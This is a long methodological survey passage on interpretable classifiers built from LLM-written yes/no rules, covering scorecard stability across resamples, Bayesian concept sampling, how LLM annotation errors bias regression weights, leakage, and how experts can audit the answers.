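Readable models can be fairly stable without an LLM. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tests an additive model in which one feature's effect can depend on conditions on the others. Across 24 datasets, five refits on overlapping samples agreed for 77% of the 376 features on whether the effect needed any such condition, and for 71% on the full set of conditions. (These figures include features for which all five refits agreed that no condition was needed.)

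A method that is stable on one dataset may be unstable on another. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), one kind of logistic regression had a stability score of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.22 on another, although both datasets had very many features. The methods in that study had similar test accuracy but different stability, so a developer can't infer stability from a good benchmark score.

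### Scorecards that count yes answers

The most detailed resampling results for LLM-written rules come from the Rule Forest system of Griffin and colleagues. They collected profiles of 9,192 founders of US companies started between 2010 and 2016. They used 497 founders to write questions and 491 to screen those questions, leaving 8,204 for evaluation, of whom 158 (1.9%) were successes.

GPT-4o-mini was given 20 founders at a time, half of them successful where possible, and wrote ten yes/no questions about founders in general. After 25 rounds it had produced 240 usable questions. Most were near-paraphrases of each other, and a filter for similar wording left 62. The researchers dropped twelve of these because they did no better than chance on the screening founders. GPT-4o-mini then answered every remaining question for every founder, with a separate call for each answer. The calls cost about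 $21 and would take 67 hours if run one after another.

The rest of the procedure uses no LLM. In each training sample, the system removes questions whose answers nearly coincide, ranks the others by their individual F0.5 scores, and keeps the top $N$. A founder gets one point for every yes, and the scorecard flags founders with at least $T$ points. Cross-validation inside each training sample determines $N$ and $T$. The median scorecard had eight questions and required six yeses. Both numbers varied, but $T$ stayed close to three quarters of $N$.

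The LLM answered yes to seven of eight questions about one flagged founder, who went on to succeed. The yeses included media recognition, venture capital experience and a senior role at an earlier startup, and the only no was for a mainly technical background. An investor can work through a card with these answers in a minute, although nobody has verified them.

### Equal weights and learned weights

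The scorecard is a linear model in which every chosen question has a weight of 1. Griffin and colleagues compared it with an elastic net, which learned weights from the same answers, and with direct predictions by OpenAI's o3 model, which was given four labelled examples. The last row of the table adds questions from an investor.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight vote | 10.3% | 8.0% | 0.097 |
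| Elastic net | 11.2% | 6.6% | 0.098 |
| o3, predicting directly | 7.7% | 19.6% | 0.088 |
| Equal-weight vote with investor's questions | 16.4% | 6.4% | 0.125 |

The vote's shortlist had about 120 founders, roughly 13 of whom succeeded. Finding 13 successes at random would take about 660 profiles.

Griffin and colleagues conclude that equal weights do not measurably reduce accuracy. But the 95% interval for the difference between the vote and the elastic net, from −0.032 to +0.035, is wide enough that either method could be about a third better than the other.

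They connect the result to *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued for equal weights. An equal weight is almost certainly wrong for any given rule, but it doesn't change with the sample, whereas a learned weight can be far off when successes are scarce. Suppose a rule holds for 150 founders, of whom 5 succeed, and doesn't hold for 640, of whom 10 succeed. In a model with only this rule, its weight is 0.78, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to +1.86. With ten times as many founders and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.43 and 1.12. In the smaller sample, a weight of 1 is a reasonable guess that the data could hardly improve on.

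When Griffin and colleagues varied the number of successes, the elastic net gained more from additional successes than the vote did. At the natural success rate of 1.9%, the vote's F0.5 rose from 0.088 in the smallest samples to 0.096 with all 158 successes, while the elastic net's rose from 0.043 to 0.092. At a success rate of 5%, the elastic net caught up at about 100 successes. The vote's lead was largest with 15 successes whether they held the success rate or the sample size constant, so the number of successes seems to matter more than their rate. The elastic net also had the larger gap between training and test scores in 18 of 20 settings, which suggests that it overfit more.

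Even so, the ranking of the two methods on the full data is uncertain. The elastic net is ahead by 0.001 in the main comparison and behind by 0.004 in this one, although both comparisons used all 158 successes.

The researchers repeated the test on 5,000 loan requests from Kiva, a site where lenders jointly fund small loans. The task was to predict which requests would expire without full funding, which happened to 4.4% of them. The elastic net was slightly better on the full data. The researchers then lowered the rate by removing unfunded loans, and the vote was better at every lower rate they tried. They call this a qualitative replication because the gaps were small. Removing unfunded loans also left fewer examples to learn from, so the Kiva results can't separate the effect of a low rate from that of having few unfunded examples.

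### How many questions two folds share

With 15 successes, the elastic nets fitted in two different folds shared an average of 13% of their chosen questions, compared with 51% for the vote. In ten-fold cross-validation, two training samples share eight ninths of their founders, and here they would share 11 to 13 of the 15 successes. Swapping one or two successful founders and some unsuccessful ones was enough to replace most of the elastic net's questions. An expert who had approved one version would have seen few of the questions in the next.

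Some of the 51% overlap would also be expected by chance, because both methods chose from the same set of questions in this test. If that set had about 22 questions, as was typical after the filter for similar answers, two random selections of eight would overlap by about 36% on the Dice-Sørensen measure. Random selections of three would overlap by about 14%, so the elastic net's 13% may be no better than chance if it kept that few. These baselines are rough because Griffin and colleagues don't report how many questions each method kept with 15 successes or which overlap formula they used.

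Low overlap between the rules chosen in different folds can exaggerate how much a model has changed. If two questions pick out largely the same founders, a method may keep one question in one fold and replace it with the other in the next. That swap counts as a complete change, even though most founders' scores stay nearly the same.

Stability also means something different for the two methods. The elastic net can keep a question from one fold to the next but change its weight, and the overlap doesn't measure that change. The vote's weights can't change because the researchers fixed them at 1. An expert who approves these equal weights is therefore approving a convention, and she has no estimate from the data to compare it with.

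### Rewriting the questions

Griffin and colleagues repeated only the selection of questions in each fold. They generated the questions once and reused them, because writing and answering new ones for every fold would have cost too much. They acknowledge that another prompt or temperature (the setting for how randomly an LLM picks its words) might produce different questions. The overlap for the whole pipeline could therefore be lower than 51%.

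The choice of LLM for writing the questions made more difference than the choice between voting and weighting:

| Model that wrote the questions | F0.5, vote | F0.5, elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.079 | 0.066 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

GPT-4o-mini's lead over GPT-5.2 for the vote has a 95% interval of +0.005 to +0.097. This is surprising because GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model. Griffin and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2 had far fewer questions left after duplicates were removed. Their interval accounts for the choice of founders but not for chance variation in the questions each model wrote, and a second set from GPT-5.2 might have done better. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that small models write better questions in general. It does show that two readable scorecards for the same task can differ in F0.5 by a factor of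 two, even though an investor might find both sensible.

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* treats steady accuracy as a sign of a robust feature set. On emotions in online comments, the accuracy of the evolved features had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across three splits, compared with 6.2 for the initial set. But two runs could reach the same accuracy with entirely different features. To measure stability, the researchers would need to repeat the search on new samples and compare the resulting features. Within a single search, only three of the ten original features survived for emotions and only one of ten for news topics. The search replaces features on purpose, so this turnover isn't a fault, but it shows that the LLM can supply many alternatives that a reader of the final list doesn't see.

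### An investor's eight questions

Griffin and colleagues also tested the effect of having an expert edit the list. A general partner at an early-stage venture firm wrote eight questions to replace eight of the LLM's. One was whether the founder had sold an earlier startup for more than $50 million, and another was whether a reputable public company had bought it. GPT-4o-mini answered the new questions, which were then ranked in the same way as the others.

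With the investor's questions, precision rose from 10.3% to 16.4%, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.7 to +13.5 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance. The shortlist also became shorter. The published precision and recall imply about 10 successes among 62 flagged founders with the questions, compared with 13 among 123 without them. A model that flags only its strongest candidates will usually have higher precision, so a fair comparison would use the 62 top-scoring founders on the original scorecard. The researchers compared lists of equal length only with o3. At about 60 founders, the edited scorecard had a precision of 15.0% and o3 had 7.7%. At 402 founders, the length of o3's original list, the two had equal precision.

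When the researchers added the new questions, they also loosened the filter for similar answers so that it wouldn't remove rare questions as duplicates. This left 47–49 questions to choose from instead of 21–24. The larger pool probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because partly loosening the filter had slightly lowered the F0.5 of the LLM-only scorecard, to 0.088. A run with only the LLM's questions and the fully loosened filter would have settled this.

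It is also unclear whether the pool stayed the same size before that filter. Griffin and colleagues write that the investor's questions replaced others. But 62 questions minus the 12 that failed the screening leaves 50, and the elastic net in this comparison received 58.

If the gain is real, an investor can improve a scorecard without knowing any statistics. The effect of an edit is easy to follow because a new question adds one point for each founder who gets a yes, whereas adding a question to a logistic regression also changes the other weights. The elastic net seemed to benefit less from the investor's questions. Its precision was 10.3% with the same 58 questions, though the interval for its difference from the vote also includes zero.

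The investor wrote questions, and the founders' outcomes then determined which of the questions were useful. This tested the investor's knowledge but did not validate the scorecard's predictions, because the investor did not judge whether the LLM's questions were sound, its answers were true, or a flagged founder deserved a meeting. The investor's work most resembles the task of finding what a model leaves out, since a question about the price of an earlier sale fills an obvious gap. But the paper doesn't say whether the investor noticed the gap by reading the LLM's list or simply wrote down what investors usually look for.

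### Sampling many sets of rules

A developer can report uncertainty about the rules directly instead of choosing one set and testing its stability afterwards. Feng and colleagues' system, BC-LLM, produces many sets of concepts, which are yes/no questions. Sets that the data support better should appear more often. If a concept appears in 15 of 20 sets, the system gives it a probability of 75%.

The approach is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, meaning how plausible each concept was before anyone looked at the outcomes, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. The number of possible concepts is unlimited, so nobody can write the prior down. BC-LLM uses the LLM's background knowledge in its place and proceeds as follows:

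1. An LLM lists short phrases that describe each case, such as "kidney disease". A regression on these phrases finds the most predictive ones, and the LLM turns them into a first set of concepts.
2. The system removes one concept from the set. On a random half of the cases, it finds which phrases best predict what the remaining concepts miss.
3. The LLM reads the top phrases and proposes ten candidate replacements, with a probability for each.
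4. The LLM answers all ten questions for every case.
5. The system picks one candidate, favouring those that fit well, and uses the other half of the cases to decide whether it replaces the old concept.

It then removes the next concept and repeats the process, usually going through the whole set five times. In the simplest version, with one candidate at a time, the probability of accepting the replacement is

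$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\text{other half's outcomes} \mid \text{new set, first half})}{p(\text{other half's outcomes} \mid \text{old set, first half})}\right\}$$

The system always accepts a candidate that makes the outcomes in the other half more probable. If a candidate makes them 0.4 times as probable, the system accepts it with a 40% chance. It accepts some worse candidates in order to visit sets in proportion to their support, rather than find only the best one.

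Splitting the cases in half is a compromise. With no data, most of the LLM's proposals would be irrelevant and the search would be slow, but if the LLM were given all the data, the formula would accept every proposal and no cases would be left to correct the LLM's mistakes.

Feng and colleagues prove that the best set's long-run share of the sampled sets approaches 100% as the data grow, even if the LLM's stated probabilities are inconsistent. The theorem requires a single best set that is clearly better than all others, and an LLM that keeps proposing its members with at least some minimum probability. "Best" means most predictive given the LLM's answers, so if the LLM systematically misreads notes about smoking, more data won't correct that.

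In practice, the system takes few samples. In a test on hospital readmissions, every published probability is a multiple of 1/17, such as 0.76, 0.47 and 0.06, which suggests that the probabilities come from 17 sets of concepts. Successive sets differ by at most one concept, so they contain much less information than 17 independent searches would. To measure uncertainty, Feng and colleagues recommend about ten passes instead of five.

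A concept's probability can also be misleading when another concept means much the same thing. In the readmission model, "history of drug use" has a probability of 0.76 and "substance dependence" has 0.06. A clinician who read only the second figure might conclude that addiction hardly matters, but the figure is probably low because the model already uses the first concept. The researchers print the concepts in a tree that groups similar ones, so a reader can consider them together.

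Predictions are averaged over all the sampled sets, so they no longer decompose exactly, as with FeatLLM's 20 runs. A developer can still show one set, which does decompose exactly, but that set alone didn't produce the prediction.

### Birds and readmissions

Feng and colleagues first tried BC-LLM on photographs of birds, with a separate task for each of 37 families, and didn't tell the LLM that the labels were species. Accuracy averaged 68.0%, compared with 65.8% for a model built on human-annotated concepts and 66.4% for a neural network, but the intervals overlapped widely. For buntings, BC-LLM moved from vague concepts towards distinguishing ones as the training data grew, and fewer different concepts appeared across the sampled sets. BC-LLM's predictions for species missing from the training data were also less confident than those of a method that chose a single set of LLM-proposed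 concepts, though the neural network's were less confident still.

The readmission test started with a hospital data science team's model for heart failure patients, which used laboratory results and similar measurements and had an AUC of 0.60. BC-LLM trained on 1,000 patients and added four concepts from their discharge notes, which raised the AUC to 0.64 on 500 other patients. The 95% interval for the new AUC is 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement is uncertain.

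Four clinicians then rated about 25 concepts and features for relevance to readmission, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), without knowing which method had produced each one. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and those of the other methods averaged 2.1 or less. After learning the sources, the clinicians said that some concepts suggested things the hospital could do, such as making sure follow-up appointments are scheduled.

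The blinding makes the ratings more credible, but the ratings cover only the first and easiest check, whether a concept is clear and relevant. The clinicians didn't compare the LLM's answers with patients' notes, judge the weights or review individual predictions. They also didn't rate several resampled versions of the model, so the 2.5 rating applies only to the concepts from this run.

### Tests with planted features

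A rule that returns in every sample can still be wrong, and with real data nobody knows the full list of correct rules. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating test data from rules they choose themselves.

Feng and colleagues took real hospital notes and invented an outcome for each patient based on five facts: drinking, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. BC-LLM had to find these facts from the notes and outcomes, without being told what the outcome meant. It recovered more of them than the competing methods did, and with 400 notes it predicted as well as a model given all five. As the number of notes grew from 100 to 800, its sets of concepts concentrated on these facts. It kept alternating between several versions of the smoking question, which is sensible because they fit the data equally well.

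The test was easy in two ways. The planted weights had absolute values of 4 or 5, so a single fact multiplied or divided the odds by about 55 or more, whereas a prior exit in the founder example multiplies them by 2.5. The researchers also gave the system only the sections of the notes on the main complaint and social history, where doctors record drinking, smoking and employment. A test with weights of 0.5 and full-length notes would give developers better evidence about real applications.

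In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) generated 200 cover letters for a software security job, with no outcome attached. They planted 16 features to recover, such as years of experience, level of education and open-source work. An LLM compared 4,000 pairs of letters, listed the differences in each pair and recorded which letter showed more of each. A second LLM call grouped these differences into 32 features.

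A statistical model then used the remarks to score every letter on every feature. Let $\Delta$ be the first letter's score on a feature minus the second's. In this model, the LLM is more likely to mention the feature when $|\Delta|$ is larger, and a separate term for each feature captures how readily the LLM mentions it regardless of the letters. When the LLM mentions the feature, it names the first letter as stronger with probability $\sigma(\Delta + \beta)$, where $\beta$ captures any bias towards whichever letter comes first. The researchers dropped 11 features whose scores were too unreliable, including narrative tone, which the LLM mentioned fairly often but not consistently for the same letters.

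The remaining 21 features recovered all 16 planted ones, meaning that each planted feature had a correlation above 0.4 with the scores of at least one discovered feature. When GPT-5.4 instead read all the letters at once and listed the features, it recovered 13. That approach cost $0.26, compared with $3.45 for the pairwise method.

The perfect score came from a single run. When Arnaudo and colleagues resampled the comparisons and repeated the grouping, the pairwise method usually recovered 14 or 15 of the 16 planted features. They also ran both methods on 50 resamples of the letters, and the pairwise method recovered about two more planted features on average (95% interval 0.2 to 4), so its advantage seems real. They reused the LLM's original comparisons throughout because repeating them would have cost too much, so these figures leave out any variation in the LLM's answers.

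The letters were also simpler than real ones. The researchers assembled them from ten templates and kept the planted features nearly uncorrelated, whereas real applicants with more experience tend to have held more senior jobs. The letters had no outcomes, so the test measured only whether the method finds features present in a text and could not measure whether it finds the ones that predict success.

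### When names return but weights don't

Arnaudo and colleagues also varied the LLM instead of the sample. Four LLMs from different companies compared the same pairs of student essays, said which essay was better overall and gave their reasons. The LLMs largely agreed on which qualities mattered but not on how much each one mattered. On one set of essays, the estimated importance of control over the thesis was between 0.94 and 1.01 for all four, while the estimated importance of sentence-level control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. All four still ranked the essays much as human graders did, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.92. If a teacher approved the list of qualities, the list would hardly change with a different LLM, but the weights behind a particular grade could still differ by a factor of two or more.

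The same feature names may also return because of the LLM's general knowledge rather than the data. In another test, the researchers predicted which of two replies in an online debate had changed the original poster's mind. Predictions using sixteen features from the pairwise method were correct for 62.1% of 800 pairs. Predictions using sixteen features that GPT-5.4 had proposed from a short task description, without seeing any debates, were correct for 61.3%, and those using reply length alone were correct for 59.3%. All three intervals overlap.

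An LLM that relies mostly on general knowledge will propose similar rules for almost any sample, so a high overlap between resamples would reveal little about the cases. A developer could check for this by shuffling the outcomes at random and rerunning the whole pipeline, including the step where the LLM proposes rules. If the LLM proposes the same rules for shuffled outcomes, their return in the real resamples is evidence of what the LLM tends to propose, and only their performance on new cases can show whether they predict anything.

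## Measurement studies of whether the yes/no answers are true

The example scorecard from Griffin and colleagues flags any founder with at least six yeses out of eight, and the founder in the example got seven. If two of her yeses were false, she should have scored five and not been flagged. Even if each answer has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, all eight are right for only about two founders in three.

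The LLM that answers the questions is as opaque as one that predicts success directly, but an investor can check an answer such as whether a founder has worked in venture capital without waiting to see whether her company succeeds. Griffin and colleagues concede that their model's interpretability lies in "its readable aggregation, not in verified answers", and suggest a human audit as future work.

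### A rare rule in numbers

Take a rule that truly holds for 3% of founders. Suppose the evaluator LLM answers yes for 90% of the founders for whom it holds (its *sensitivity*) and no for 95% of the others (its *specificity*). Among 10,000 founders, the answers would be as follows:

| | Rule holds | Rule doesn't hold | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM answers yes | 270 | 485 | 755 |
| LLM answers no | 30 | 9,215 | 9,245 |
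| All | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The LLM answers correctly for 95% of founders, but only 270 of its 755 yes answers (36%) are true, because founders who don't satisfy the rule outnumber those who do 32 to 1. If the rule held for half of all founders, 95% of the yes answers would be true at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Now suppose founders succeed 27% of the time when the rule holds and 8.5% when it doesn't. The rule's true lift is about 3.0. But founders who get a yes from the LLM succeed only 15.1% of the time, because most of them don't satisfy the rule, so the measured lift is 1.7. A logistic regression with only this rule would learn a weight of 0.64 from the LLM's answers and 1.38 from the true ones.

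If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, a simple formula gives the loss. Let $f$ be the share of yeses that are false and $g$ the share of noes that are false. Then

$$\text{measured gap in success rates} = (1 - f - g) \times \text{true gap}.$$

Here $f$ is 0.642 and $g$ is 0.003, so a true gap of 18.5 percentage points shrinks to 6.6. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, credits the result to a 1973 paper by the economist Dennis Aigner.

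The weight combines how much the fact matters with how well the LLM detects it, and an investor can't separate the two by looking at the number. So an investor who thinks 0.64 is too low for such an important fact may be right about the fact's importance.

In this example, the LLM's false yeses cause nearly all of the reduction in the weight. Eliminating them would raise the weight to 1.37, while eliminating the true cases it missed would raise it only to 0.69.

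The share of founders who get a yes to a question gives a rough check on false yeses without any expert labels. Griffin and colleagues report that three of the investor's questions get a yes for only 1–4% of founders. At most 4% of founders can then get a false yes to such a question, so the LLM must correctly answer no for at least about 96% of the founders who don't satisfy it, though most of its yeses could still be false.

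### Errors that follow the outcome

Errors can also inflate a weight. Suppose the rule holds for 3% of successful founders and 3% of unsuccessful ones, so its true weight is zero. The LLM again detects 90% of the true cases. When the rule doesn't hold, it wrongly answers yes for 15% of successful founders but only 5% of unsuccessful ones, perhaps because an impressive profile makes a yes more likely. If 9% of founders succeed overall, those with a yes succeed 18.4% of the time and those with a no 8.1%. The regression then learns a weight of +0.94 instead of zero.

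This rule would score well on a benchmark test, because the LLM's yes answers do predict success. An investor would see a plausible statement weighted about as heavily as a prior exit is in the founder model. She could discover the problem only by comparing the answers with the profiles.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) demonstrates both kinds of distortion with simulated data from an imagined drug trial, in which an LLM reads 10,000 patient records and labels whether each mentions a side effect. The drug's true coefficient is 1.0.

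| Simulated errors in the labels | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labels give the estimate of the drug's risk that is closest to the truth. The other two sets are almost equally accurate, but one makes the drug look riskier than it is, and the other makes it look less risky. An evaluator LLM's accuracy alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether its errors make a weight too high or too low, or by how much.

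### A precise label that misses half the cases

Farahat measured this kind of distortion in real data, using the LLM's answer as a predictor, as a rule-based classifier does. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Farahat then used a linear regression to estimate the pay gap between remote and other jobs, controlling for industry, experience level and work type.

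When the model labeled a posting as remote, the posting's text supported the label about 95% of the time. But the model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote, and a developer who checked only the yes answers would not have found these errors.

The model also missed remote postings more often when the job was better paid. Among comparable remote postings, the jobs it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. It usually caught postings with "this is a remote position" near the top and overlooked those that mentioned remote work once in a long description or a paragraph about benefits. Long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs.

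Farahat separated the effects of the errors by altering the labels and refitting the regression. Coefficients are in log pay, so 0.15 means about 16% more pay.

| Labels in the regression | Coefficient for remote work |
|---|---|
| Employer's own field | 0.150 |
| LLM's labels | 0.086 |
| LLM's labels without the false yeses | 0.077 |
| LLM's labels without the misses | 0.153 |
| Same number of misses, chosen at random | 0.128 |

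Removing the misses restored the coefficient, while removing the false yeses made it slightly worse. About two thirds of the loss came from which postings the model missed, and one third from how many it missed. This is the reverse of the rare-rule example, where false yeses caused the loss. Farahat shows that both patterns are possible. False yeses usually matter more when a rule is rare and errors are random, but misses can matter more if the missed cases have unusual outcomes. Determining which pattern applies to a given rule requires checking some of the model's no answers.

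When Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the postings, the 95% interval from the LLM's labels never contained the right coefficient. Labeling more postings only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

The result comes from one dataset and one small model. A stronger LLM might well find a mention of remote work at the end of a long posting. But founder profiles and hospital notes also vary in length, and longer ones may describe more successful founders or sicker patients.

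### How often annotation errors change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Large Language Model Hacking*. "LLM hacking" is their term for reaching a wrong conclusion, deliberately or by accident, because of the choice of LLM or prompt. They had 18 LLMs label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, including stance, ideology and humor, using several prompts each. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with each set of LLM labels.

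These regressions predict the LLM's label from the group (here, the party), whereas a rule-based classifier predicts the group from the label. With a single yes/no predictor and a yes/no outcome, the logistic coefficient is the same in both directions, so a one-rule classifier that guessed the party from the LLM's answer would have exactly the weight that Baumann and colleagues estimated. With several rules, the match is no longer exact.

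GPT-4o, one of the best LLMs they tested, had these results:

- If human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time.
- If human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.
- If both showed a difference in the same direction, its size was off by 41% on average.

The headline figure of 31% wrong conclusions averages the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference. The smallest LLMs reached 50%.

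A significance test on LLM-answered rules may therefore accept many more than the nominal 5% of useless rules. The 26% probably overstates the risk, because it includes cases where the result was just above the 0.05 threshold with human labels and just below it with LLM labels. Error rates peaked near the threshold but remained substantial further away.

Accurate labels only partly reduced the risk of wrong conclusions. In one task, the labels had an F1 score of 93% (a measure that weights precision and recall equally), but the conclusions drawn from them were wrong half the time. The risk was also unrelated to how well human annotators agreed with each other, so a developer can't assume that an LLM will answer a question reliably just because experts find it easy.

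These LLMs are about two years old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But improvement slowed as the models got larger. In the Llama family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters cut the risk only from 37% to 32%.

Yang and Wang also found that the choice of LLM affects the results of a real study. They had eight LLMs replace human raters in grading pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme in 30 US schools. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the LLM grades, compared with 0.44 with the human grades. The LLM that agreed best with the human raters didn't produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

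### Correcting the weights

Several methods combine the LLM's labels for every case with expert labels for a sample. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced one called design-based supervised learning. In their simulation, labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time. Their method repairs this by replacing each label with

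$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{g}_i).$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is a statistical prediction of the expert's label, based on the LLM's label and other information about the case. $R_i$ is 1 if an expert labeled the case and 0 otherwise, $y_i$ is the expert's label, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the researcher chose the case for labeling.

If she labels 100 of 10,000 documents at random, $\pi_i$ is 0.01 and each checked document stands for 100. If the LLM's prediction for one of them is 0.2 and she says yes, its value becomes 0.2 + 100 × (1 − 0.2) = 80.2. An unchecked document keeps its prediction as its value. These values average out correctly even if the LLM is badly biased, so they can be used to estimate a coefficient, but a value like 80.2 is useless as an answer about one document.

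Egami and colleagues designed the method to handle errors in outcomes, not predictors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists two R packages, dsl and pspa, that also handle predictors. Farahat applies a similar correction to predictors within groups of comparable cases, which raises the remote-work coefficient from 0.086 to about 0.14.

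The correction makes estimates less precise. Baumann and colleagues found that corrected estimates produced far fewer false discoveries than those from mixed human and LLM labels, but missed up to 60 percentage points more real differences. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall risk, at about 20%. For rules that rarely hold, even 1,000 labels may be too few. A random sample of 1,000 founders would include about 30 for whom the 3% rule holds, of whom about eight succeeded.

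A developer also shouldn't use the corrected weight for unchecked answers. In the rare-rule example, the corrected weight of 1.38 would give every founder with a yes a 27% chance of success, but founders with an unchecked yes succeed only 15% of the time, so 0.64 is the right weight for them. Once an investor has confirmed from the record that the rule holds, the chance is 27%, and a classifier that still adds 0.64 will underrate the founder.

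So confirming a yes answer should change the prediction, even though the activation stays at 1. The logistic regressions described so far have one weight per rule, but a classifier meant for expert checking would need two, one for an unchecked yes and one for a confirmed yes.

### When a rule passes on the LLM's own prediction

Suppose a hospital's model includes the rule "Does the note suggest a poor outlook?" The evaluator LLM reads the whole note, predicts how the patient will do, and answers yes. The regression gives the rule a large weight because the LLM is good at predicting. The largest factor named in the model is then itself a prediction, as with the food-recall feature for the type of hazard.

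Researchers who study concept bottleneck models call this *leakage*, meaning that the value of a concept carries information about the outcome beyond the concept itself. Leakage is harder to notice if the rule looks like a fact. For example, Griffin and colleagues' list includes a question about whether a founder has a "strong personal brand". This question has no clear threshold, so the LLM may answer doubtful cases based on its general impression of the founder.

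Graded answers leave more room for leakage than yes/no answers, as when the bird detector returned 0.2 for a gray breast that wasn't there. But *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) argues that keeping an LLM's probabilities, rather than just its top answer, can make regressions that include some human labels more efficient. Developers may have to choose between a better estimate and an answer with a plain meaning.

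If experts have labeled a sample of cases, one way to measure leakage is to fit the final regression twice, once on the experts' answers and once on the LLM's. If the LLM's answers predict the outcome better on new cases, the extra accuracy can't come from the facts that the rules name. This comparison is easy with the datasets behind the original concept bottleneck models, which include human labels for every concept, but for LLM-written rules someone has to create the labels.

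The other check for leakage is to compare outcomes between the LLM's yeses and noes only in cases where the expert says a rule is false. In the example with the spurious weight of +0.94, founders with a false yes succeed 23% of the time, and those with a correct no succeed 8% of the time. Without leakage, the two rates should be about the same, unless the LLM's mistakes are correlated with some other trait related to success.

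This comparison depends on accurate expert labels. In Farahat's data, the LLM labeled some postings "remote" when the employers' field did not. Readers who checked the text found that 86% of these postings were remote, so the errors were mostly in the employers' field. Without that check, the results would have suggested leakage, because these postings paid more than correctly labeled on-site postings in all ten groups.

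A developer can test for leakage without expert labels by deleting the passage that supports an answer and asking the question again. If the LLM still answers yes to "Does the note record heart failure?" after the diagnosis is deleted, it must be inferring the answer from something else. The inference may be medically sound, but the rule no longer tests whether the note records the diagnosis.

Several defences follow from how leakage arises:

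- **Factual wording.** "Does the note record a previous admission within six months?" leaves less room for a forecast than "Does the patient seem likely to return?" The prompt in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* asks for concrete features of this kind.
- **A supporting quotation.** The LLM must copy the passage that justifies each yes. A program can confirm that the passage appears in the text, and an expert can read one sentence instead of the whole note. A no usually has nothing to quote, so this doesn't help to find misses.
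- **A "not stated" answer.** Griffin and colleagues' prompt allows only yes or no. If a profile doesn't mention advisory boards, the LLM has to guess, and its guess may depend on the rest of the profile. A third answer removes the need to guess, but it requires a second weight, and missing information can itself predict the outcome.
- **A narrow prompt.** The evaluator doesn't need to know what the classifier predicts. Asking one question per call also stops earlier answers from influencing later ones, but it multiplies the cost.

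The first two also make each answer quicker for an expert to check. The developer has to measure whether they reduce leakage in a particular system.

### Auditing the answers

Auditors have to check the yes and no answers separately. In Farahat's data, the group of postings where remote work was rarest had 44 remote jobs among the 3,536 postings that the LLM labeled "not remote", while the group where it was most common had 743 among 2,852. A sample of 100 noes would therefore contain about one missed remote job if drawn from the first group and about 26 if drawn from the second. Farahat recommends sampling from every group, and most heavily where the LLM is likely to have missed true cases.

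For a rule-based classifier, the audit could go as follows:

1. For each rule, write a definition that settles borderline cases, such as whether an unpaid role counts as venture capital experience.
2. Draw separate random samples of cases with a yes and cases with a no. Sample more heavily from the noes that a keyword search or a second LLM marks as doubtful, and record each case's chance of selection.
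3. Have two experts answer the question from the text, without seeing the LLM's answer, the outcome or the classifier's prediction.
4. Resolve disagreements, weight the results by the chances of selection, and report the share of false yeses and false noes for each rule.
5. Compare the errors between cases with good and bad outcomes, since errors that follow the outcome can create a weight from nothing.

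Blinding matters because seeing the outcome can influence experts too. When a person in Farahat's audit could see the salary, the labels tracked pay about three times as steeply as when the salary was hidden, though the difference wasn't conclusive. Hiding the outcome isn't always easy, since removing every sentence that mentioned pay also removed the evidence of remote work from 6–12% of postings.

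Farahat's protocol allows one of the two readers to be an LLM. Claude read the audit records first, and Farahat made or reconciled every final decision. Using an LLM reader saves time, but it may miss the same things as the evaluator.

The sample size depends on how rare the errors are. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of a rule's yeses are false, an expert must check 59 randomly chosen yeses and find no errors, because a rule with 5% false yeses would pass that test less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If she finds one error, she must check 93 in total and find no others. If she checks 100 and finds five errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of false yeses is about 2% to 11%.

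Checking the noes takes far more work. If an expert checks 300 noes for the 3% rule and finds no misses, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the noes are false. But 1% of 9,245 noes is about 92 founders, and the LLM correctly answered yes for only 270, so it might still have missed about a quarter of the true cases. Checking the doubtful noes first is the practical way to narrow this range.

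Checking 59 yes answers and 300 no answers for each of eight questions means checking 2,872 answers in total. At one minute each, this takes one expert about 48 hours, and adding a second reader doubles the total hours. Griffin and colleagues spent about $21 to have an LLM answer all the questions.

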